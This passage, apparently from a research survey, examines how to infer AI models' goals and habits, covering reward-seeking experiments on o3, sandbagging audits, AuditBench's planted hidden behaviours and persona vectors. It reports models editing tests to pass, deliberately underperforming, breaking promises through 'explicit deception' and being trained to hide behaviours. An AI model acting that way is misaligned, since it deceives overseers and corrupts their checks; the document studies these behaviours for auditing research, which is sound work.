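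Smith and colleagues agree that a detector that does even slightly better than chance would be useful. Their objection applies when a detector's alarm is the only evidence for an expensive decision, such as pausing a release. Success at finding planted flaws is weak support for such a decision, because the model may be hiding something nobody planted. Nearly all participants in the FAR.AI workshop agreed that researchers working on deception detection must explain how they established whether a model was lying. The participants also wanted a higher standard for safety claims about a released model than for a paper introducing a new technique.

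## Goals pursued across many situations

A goal is an outcome that a model pursues across many situations. A developer about to let a model work unsupervised for a week needs to know its goals as well as what it was trying to do in a single reply, because it will still pursue those goals once the task and the supervision have changed.

### Intentions, instructions and rewards

An intention belongs to one action, so a model can meet the counterfactual test of intention in one scenario and never seek the same outcome again. The trading agent that hides its tip intends to mislead its manager about one purchase. If its goal were to keep the account, we would also expect it to resist handing the account to another agent, or to pass up a profitable trade that would trigger a review.

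An agent may pursue an outcome only while an instruction calls for it. Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight, then asks for the fastest instead. An agent that switches at once didn't have the goal of saving money, though it may have the goal of doing what users ask.

The reward used in training is also easy to mistake for a model's goal. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader gives a model's outputs a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This can happen without the model having a high score as its goal, or even representing that a score exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. As long as the coin lay at the right-hand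 end of the level, no one could tell from the agent's score which of the two it had learned.

A model may also come to pursue the reward itself. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They distinguish this from reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. A model that always skips the difficult tests may have learned only that one trick, without any general tendency to seek reward.

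### One behaviour, many reward functions

Economists have long tried to work backwards from behaviour to what an agent is after, and computer scientists call their version of the problem inverse reinforcement learning. The agent moves between states by taking actions. A reward function R assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere. No experiment can rule that one out, as Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement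 Learning*, because an agent with nothing to gain might do anything, including exactly what the tester observed.

Take a coding agent that has to make a program pass a test. It can fix the program or edit the test, and then it submits its work. A working program is worth 10 on submission and γ is 0.9, so fixing the program is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and editing the test is worth 0. The grader gives 10 for a working program and rejects edited tests. The agent always fixes the program, and all of these descriptions fit:

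| What the agent does | Value of fixing | Value of editing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises working programs | 9 | 0 | Fix |
| Maximises the grader's approval | 9 | 0 | Fix |
| Maximises a shaped reward | 9 | 0 | Fix |
| Minimises the negative of working programs | −9 | 0 | Fix |
| Has nothing to gain | 0 | 0 | Either |

Reward shaping is a training technique that adds extra rewards along the way to guide an agent. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that the additions leave the optimal policy unchanged if they have the form

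R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, as long as that number is zero once the task is over. Over a whole task, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). Every route from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best route stays the best.

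In the example, let Φ be 10 in the state where the agent has edited the test, and 0 everywhere else. Editing the test now earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 immediately, and submitting the edited test brings a penalty of 10, which is worth −9 after discounting. The total is still 0. As a description of what the agent wants, though, the shaped reward describes a very different agent, one that is drawn to tampering with tests and held back only by the penalty for submitting the result.

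An agent's occasional mistakes reveal part of its reward function, but not all of it. Suppose the agent sometimes picks a worse action, and does so less often the worse the action is. The frequencies then show how much better it rates one option than another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much remains unknown. With 10 states and 3 actions, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. The frequencies add up to 1 in each state, so they supply only 20 independent numbers and leave 10 free.

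### Wants and abilities

All of this assumes that the agent is good at achieving its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into actions and may have biases and make errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Without any assumption about the planner, every reward function fits that policy, because the planner might produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

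They then define a reversed planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Applying it to −R gives

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

so an agent that maximises R and one that minimises −R behave identically.

Preferring the simpler explanation does little to decide between such pairs, because the two are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and two minus signs add almost nothing to that length. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the largest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person's values and biases would take a longer program, but they support this claim with a qualitative argument, not a proof.

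They were concerned about a machine that infers what people want and acts on it, which would be disastrous if it mistook what they want for its opposite. That mistake matters less to someone who only wants to predict a model, because the two agents do the same thing in every situation. Telling what a model wants from what it can do is more of a problem. A model that scores 40% on a biology test may be unable to do better, or it may be holding back.

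### What more situations can settle

Now suppose the test is faulty, so that a working program fails it, and the grader no longer notices edits to the test. An agent that wants working programs still fixes the program, while one that wants the grader's approval edits the test. This one new situation separates the two goals that a developer would most want to tell apart.

Amin and Singh show that observing an agent in a small number of well-chosen environments can determine its reward function almost completely, if the agent always acts optimally, its reward depends only on the state it reaches, and the tester can design the environments freely. The tester still can't rule out a constant reward or determine the reward's scale and starting point. Changing the scale and starting point doesn't affect the agent's incentives, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

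Shaping is harder to rule out. Changing how much the agent discounts the future can expose it. With γ at 0.4, fixing the program is worth 4 under either reward. Editing the test is still worth 0 under the original reward but 9 − 0.4 × 10 = 5 under the shaped one, so an agent with the shaped reward would now edit the test. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant if the agent is noisily optimal and its reward depends only on the state and the action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if the reward may also depend on the state the action leads to, shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, so changing the environment alone can't rule it out. Changing the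 discount factor is awkward with a language model because nobody can directly set how much it discounts the future.

Observing an agent in more environments cannot rule out the reversed planner, which has the opposite goals and acts to defeat them. That takes an explicit assumption, such as that the agent tends to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share assumptions of this kind, since they often agree about what others want. Davidson's interpreter makes a similar assumption, that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true.

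These theorems describe agents with a fixed reward function and a known list of states. A language model may pursue different outcomes in a chat and in a coding task. Testers also can't easily create some situations, above all one in which the model is sure that nobody will ever check its work.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models do what their users and developers intend or what they think their grader rewards. These usually lead to the same behavior, so the team changed what the models believed about their situation. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt didn't work well because models noticed the test. One sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. The team therefore trained the beliefs into the models with synthetic documents, the method that Slocum and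 colleagues had studied.

Their early attempts failed for another reason. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law, and adopted the style. Changing one belief had changed another. So the researchers put two authorities in conflict. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers a style f and that users prefer the alternative, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

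gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when users prefer f)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers used log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the rate p, because a rate near 0 can't fall much and a rate near 1 can't rise much.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three model organisms, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the organism trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to the organism rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and the organism had learned its persona less well than the other two had. They may be right, but the result makes the validation less convincing.

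They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. The gaps changed little when the conflict was between users, the leadership and EU law, with no grader involved. Those gaps should also have grown if later versions had merely absorbed documents better.

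A further test put honesty at stake. The model promises a supervisor never to use a restricted file-editing tool, but needs the tool to finish its coding task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty. In one hand-picked transcript, it recalled that the leadership forbids broken promises, reasoned that passing the tests is what usually counts, and went ahead with what it called "explicit deception". A second evaluation, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

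Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks, and both learned to cheat by editing the tests. They also became more sensitive to the grader. On one style choice, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

This is better evidence of a goal than any single misdeed, because the model's choices changed with its beliefs about one authority across tasks that had little else in common. However, the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming problems, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input. The training that implants a belief may also change the model in other ways, and the researchers had to adjust the method so much that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. The method also cannot distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval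 for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The two models would behave differently once the grader no longer had power over them.

### Planted objectives and deliberate failure

Anthropic had used a similar method to build a model with a known goal for an auditing game in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained the model on documents about what reward models (networks that grade responses during training) score highly, and it began to behave in those ways. Auditors who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. One technique from the game is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) reuse this technique in *AuditBench*, their collection of models with planted behaviours.

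Activation verbalizers have also helped auditors find planted behaviours. But *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from such tools for predicting how a change to the prompt would affect behaviour that had arisen naturally. A goal that a developer trains in on purpose may be easier to find than one that emerges over a long training run.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a UK AI Security Institute game in which auditors tried to identify models that underperform on purpose. The auditors at first classified only one of five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. Once the rules let them train the models, they classified two of five correctly. Training on a single correct worked example restored full performance in every underperforming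 model, but it sometimes improved normal models too. Because one team examined only five models, the game gives no reliable error rate. The underperforming models had learned to do worse unless a password appeared in the prompt, which need not involve any goal.

### Plans in game-playing networks

Researchers have found something closer to a goal inside networks that play games, where they can check predictions against the moves that follow. The network behind the chess engine Leela represents moves it has not yet made. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, trained a probe that predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where Leela finds a single best line. Altering activations on the squares of future moves affected the network's choice unusually strongly. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the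 learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced information about positions up to seven moves ahead and found that the network considers several lines of play, though how it does this varies greatly between positions.

The most detailed readings come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network with no built-in model of the game. They trained linear probes on records of play to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board, and the predicted pushes formed paths from boxes to targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer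 one. The researchers could steer the agent by changing the represented plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network had a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead.

Researchers can decode these plans, and the networks use them, which is more than most truth probes can establish. But each plan applies to only one level, whereas a goal stays the same across levels. Every Sokoban level rewards the same result, so the network's planning could favour putting boxes on targets without any part of the network representing that result as a goal. To find a goal, researchers would need to find a representation that persists across levels and redirects the plans when they alter it. Even then, they would have to vary the game to learn whether the goal was to put boxes on targets or to achieve something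 that had always coincided with that, as reaching the right-hand end of the level coincided with getting the coin in the coin game.

A network's plan does not always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that, in a chess network, preferences learned in training can override look-ahead. In such a case, someone who read the plan would predict the wrong move. In both games, the researchers also knew what a plan would look like and which squares to check for it. Plans would be harder to find in an agent that writes code or negotiates a contract, because those tasks have no board.

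In a language model, the nearest equivalent may be a representation of the grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found with linear probes that Claude Fable 5 distinguishes training environments that are easy to cheat in from those that are not, and that the distinction grew sharper over training. Steering against the model's representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. Such a representation could matter in many tasks, unlike a route across a Sokoban board. But a model whose only goal is to be useful also has reason to keep track of who is judging its work, so finding the representation doesn't show that the model's goal is approval.

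## Habits and the prediction of behaviour

People who can't tell what a model's goals are may still be able to predict its behaviour, because much of that behaviour is habit. A habit is a stable tendency that may serve a goal, or may be left over from training and serve none.

### The devalued outcome

Psychologists have a test that distinguishes habits from actions done to reach a goal. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported on rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, the researchers made some of the rats ill after eating pellets, until those rats no longer wanted them. They then returned the rats to the lever, which now delivered nothing, so that the rats could not learn during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant. The rats that had been made ill pressed much less than the others, so they had been pressing to get the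 pellets. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing even when they no longer wanted the pellets.

A model that praises every business plan may do so to get high ratings from users or merely out of habit. A tester can try to find out which by telling the model that the company now discards the ratings. The model should then flatter less if it was flattering for the ratings, and carry on if it was acting out of habit. The tester should avoid saying that the user dislikes praise, because that would amount to an instruction, and a model might stop flattering just because it follows instructions. A model that carries on may also have a different goal, such as keeping the user talking. Discarding the ratings would not remove that reason to flatter, so the flattery would look like a habit.

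The UK AI Security Institute's underperforming models answer badly whenever a password is missing from the prompt. A scheming model might do this because a low score protects it from retraining. The tester could remove this motive by telling the model that the developer will retrain it whatever it scores. If the model believes this and still answers badly without the password, the failure is a habit. The Institute's models would probably behave this way, since their training paired the missing password with bad answers and need not have given the models a reason for answering badly.

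When a model acts out of habit, how often it has done something in a situation is a good guide to how often it will do it again, but when it acts to bring about an outcome, that record is a good guide only while the outcome keeps its value.

### Counting cases

The simplest way to find a habit is to put the model in a type of situation many times and count. For rare habits, this takes a great many trials. If the model does something at a rate p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

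n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a behaviour never appears in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, the behaviour would appear at least once in n trials more than 95% of the time. A thousand clean trials therefore rule out rates above about 0.3% at this confidence level, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. Developers have reason to care about rates this low, because at a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour occurs about a thousand times daily.

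The bound holds only for the mix of prompts the tester drew from. A model might flatter only people who say they have put their savings into a plan, and only one in five of them. A test of 10,000 prompts that included no such people would find no flattery, and the tester would conclude that the rate is below 0.03%. If such people send 1% of real requests, the true rate is 0.2%, about seven times the supposed limit. Running more prompts from the same mix would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

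Counting also throws information away. When a model refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas, the trial counts as clean whether the chance of an answer was one in a thousand or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this chance for each query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a harmful answer or by sampling the same query many times. They then looked at the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the chance of a harmful answer that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in n. In these invented figures, the factor is two-thirds:

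| One query in | −ln Q | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |

A test of 1,000 queries can indicate that some query would get a harmful answer about one time in eight, even though nobody has yet seen such a query.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using at most 1,000 queries to forecast behaviour across as many as 90,000. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The researchers also generated system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, and forecast the probability that it would pick a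 misaligned option, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, under the worst prompt. The average error was 0.05, but the test used multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act freely.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar estimates to calculate the chance of meeting at least one dangerous query. If a share F of queries lies below some danger threshold, the chance that n queries include at least one above it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F at 99.99% and 10,000 queries, the chance is 63%. Both methods still have the problem of the savers, because both assume that the test queries resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but point out that attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model.

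### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a way to read habits from a model's activations. Their persona vectors are directions in those activations that correspond to character traits, such as "evil", sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and making things up. Building a vector requires little more than a description of the trait.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used much the same method to build a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. They had Claude write 50 moral dilemmas, such as whether to give to charity or help a colleague. Qwen answered each one under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be selfish. A second model rated how altruistic each answer was, and the researchers dropped the pairs in which the instructions hadn't worked. They averaged the activations at layer 20 over each answer and took the difference between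 the altruistic and selfish averages, as for a difference-of-means truth probe. The vector scores a new answer the same way such a probe does.

Such scores track a trait that a prompt has asked for, but less closely for some traits, including sycophancy and hallucination, two of the habits that developers most want to catch. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), researchers had a language model write system prompts that called for a trait at five strengths. The strength explained 73–90% of the variation in the scores for traits such as empathy, formality and toxicity, 56–57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination.

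According to *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can also track shifts in a model's character during training and use. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues built a related direction in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They had three models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and subtracted the average activation in those roles from the activation when the model answered as its usual self. Movement along this direction predicted when a model would slip out of its usual character. The models kept their position along it when answering coding and how-to questions, but drifted in emotional conversations and when asked about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping activations within their normal range along the direction reduced such responses.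 A habit that testers observe in short, practical exchanges may therefore not persist in a long, personal conversation.

A steering vector built from how a model's answers sound may not capture how the model acts. Sun and Zhang had Qwen divide $100 with another player. Steering it towards altruism raised its average gift from $15 to $55, so its words and actions changed together. They also steered it towards forgiveness in a game where it decides how much money to trust to a player who has cheated it before. Its answers sounded more forgiving, but it trusted the other player with less. It talked about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30, so anyone predicting its move from its wording would have been wrong.

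The standard method can fail to find a direction for a trait even when the model has one. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to give any "evil" answers, so the method had nothing to average. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model did recover the trait.

Triggers are as much of a problem for persona vectors as they are for counting. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to turn "evil" only when a trigger appeared. With the trigger present, the score on the evil vector rose sharply and the behaviour followed. Without it, both stayed near their ordinary levels, so someone reading the activations on ordinary prompts would have learned no more than someone reading the answers.

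### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to find out which tools help an auditor discover a habit without knowing what to look for. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user. Another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally, and a third writes the expected test answers into its programs when a problem is impossible to solve. Some of the behaviours are more like goals, such as getting users emotionally attached.

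The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through synthetic documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard.

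| Added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. The three techniques did better than ordinary chat when the helper wrote the prompts, but not when the agent had to write them itself.

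The agent could find flattery without tools, because the model flattered people in its ordinary replies. Tools mattered for behaviours that few questions bring out. For example, one version of the model is sceptical of AI regulation only when someone discusses specific laws. On a model trained with documents, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting. It found it in 8 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into labelled features, and in 14 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. However, two of the helper-assisted prompting tools reached 15 without access to activations.

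Whether reading activations helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. When they instilled the behaviour with documents and used the weaker of the two methods to train the model not to confess, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, these tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points, regardless of how the researchers had instilled the behaviour.

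The agent didn't always reach the right answer when it had good evidence. With the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. With a model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, Petri's summaries described this behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Honesty steering made the agent's results worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

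### CHIVE

All the AuditBench behaviours were planted. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had put there on purpose, using a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four steps:

1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
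3. An agent looks for the cause. It changes one thing in the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes, usually repeating this for 10 to 15 different edits.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds its second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. The script calls the two arguments "max" and "min", and renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

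An investigation like this costs about $2 and needs no access to activations. It identifies the cue that sets off a habit, which a count of failures can't do.

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test three tools that read activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (which describes an activation in words) and a sparse autoencoder. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation, the behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt. It had to estimate the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers kept only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The predictor could consult one of the tools up to five times, but it couldn't run the edit. These are the AUROCs on 1,294 cases from Gemma, with two other predictors for comparison:

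| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Giving the predictor more tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 tune the prompts and settings overnight.

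The tools did change the predictor's estimates, sometimes for the better. In one case, a user had pasted in code recovered from a compiled program, and Gemma wrongly explained an expression in it as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising. The task was to predict whether Gemma would explain the expression the same way if shown it on its own. From the conversation alone, Opus put the probability at 0.25. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation throughout and never mentioned recovered code, which suggested a memorised association. Opus raised its estimate to 0.72, and Gemma did give the same explanation.

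In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" although the user hadn't named a channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

The descriptions usually mentioned the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output stated the causal link for three. Without a stated link, Opus tended to conclude that an edit had no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on those that did.

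Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the rigged-tool test of Claude Opus 4.6, in which an activation verbalizer had attributed the model's behaviour to its own earlier calculation. Given only a description of the behaviour, two older Claude models each named that cause as their first guess ten times out of ten.

This is strong evidence against using the tools to predict the effect of an edit, but nobody needs them for that, since running the edit shows its effect. People read activations when they can't run such an experiment, for example to learn whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. The researchers consider failure on the easier task a bad sign for such cases. However, they tested only reading. An activation may contain the connection in a form that these tools don't reveal, or finding it may require changing the model's internals.

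In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), Im, Oldfield and colleagues gave two small models accounts of moral conflicts, with and without a remark from the user that the author was in the wrong. The remark lowered the first model's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and the second's from 72.3% to 62.5%. A search of 500 responses from each model found that the first openly acknowledged the remark in 4 responses and the second in 113. By copying activations between runs with and without the remark, the researchers traced much of the remark's influence to the question itself and to filler such as line breaks and punctuation. Researchers can therefore use activations to link a cue to a behaviour, but in this case they already knew which cue to look for.

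### Why planted habits are easier to find

Karvonen and colleagues attribute these tools' success with planted habits to narrow training, which tends to leave something in the activations that doesn't belong there. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a word secret, and an auditor can find the word by looking for a concept that is active when the model starts its reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. Gemma's mistake about randomNum has no such foreign element, because its cause, the names "max" and "min", is in the prompt. The auditor needs to identify these names, out of everything in a 50-line script, as the source of the error.

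AuditBench also tests whether an auditor can discover what the habit is, whereas CHIVE names the habit and tests whether its trigger can be identified. The tools might still help someone notice a natural habit that nobody has thought to look for, for example by scanning many conversations for odd descriptions, but the CHIVE results don't test this.

Even so, success on model organisms is weak evidence that a tool will work on habits from ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues say that their own models may be easier to audit than ones whose behaviour emerged more diffusely. The training recipe alone made a large difference in AuditBench. With the same 14 behaviours, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over all the tools. Nobody knows which recipe, if any, comes close to what a developer will face.

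### Asking the model

A developer could also ask the model about its habits. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that this can work even when the model was trained only on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles over safe ones, with no description of it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a model trained on the risky choices answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about its attitude to lotteries. Another model, trained to write code with security holes, could state that "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

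In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated these experiments with training that made only very small changes to a single layer. The model trained on gambles described itself correctly every time, and the one trained on insecure code did so 85% of the time. Adding one fixed vector to the activations worked about as well as the training. The vectors for the two habits had almost nothing in common, and swapping them produced correct self-descriptions only 10–22% of the time, so the models had apparently not acquired a general ability to observe themselves.

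Models that describe their own habits correctly may not have observed themselves. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) points out that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself risk-seeking, in which case the self-description is just another trained habit. In a harder test from the same paper, researchers trained GPT-4o to choose between options using random weights for their attributes, as a flat-hunter might weigh rent against distance. The model could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices, which a general leaning towards words like "risk" wouldn't explain.

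Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to make such reports. They first produced hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known habits, then trained a single adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes each version describe its own habit when asked. The adapter also works on versions it was not trained on. On AuditBench, an agent using it succeeded in 59% of audits. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 58.0% for theirs, so the lead may be very small.

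The adapter was better at finding habits than goals. The researchers tested it on a copy of the model from Anthropic's auditing game, which had learned dozens of behaviours aimed at scoring well with reward models. The model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but never mentioned the objective behind them. On the UK AI Security Institute's underperforming models, 33.0% of answers claimed some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models, which have no such habit. That difference is useful evidence about a group of answers, but any single claim of underperformance could easily be false. The adapter also tends to falsely report habits from its training set when it is applied to a model that doesn't have them.

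Karvonen and colleagues tested self-prediction on natural behaviours. They trained two Qwen models, each on tens of thousands of CHIVE results, to say whether a certain edit would have changed an answer they had just given. Both became about as good at this as Claude Opus 4.8 was from reading the same conversation. The training also helped them with a different task, judging whether a hint in the prompt had swayed their answer.

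The researchers tested whether a model's access to its own workings helps it predict itself better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, and then on the same data about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it. Earlier studies reached conflicting results on whether models have this advantage, and more training data may be needed for it to appear across behaviours this varied. Training the Qwen models to explain their behaviour in their own words went less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

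## Translating activations into sentences

A probe can detect only the property its training examples are labelled for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. Developers couldn't have used a probe to find out why, because training one requires a hypothesis and labelled examples of it, and at first nobody had a hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder can detect a wider range of properties, but only the features it has learned, and somebody has to work out what each one means.

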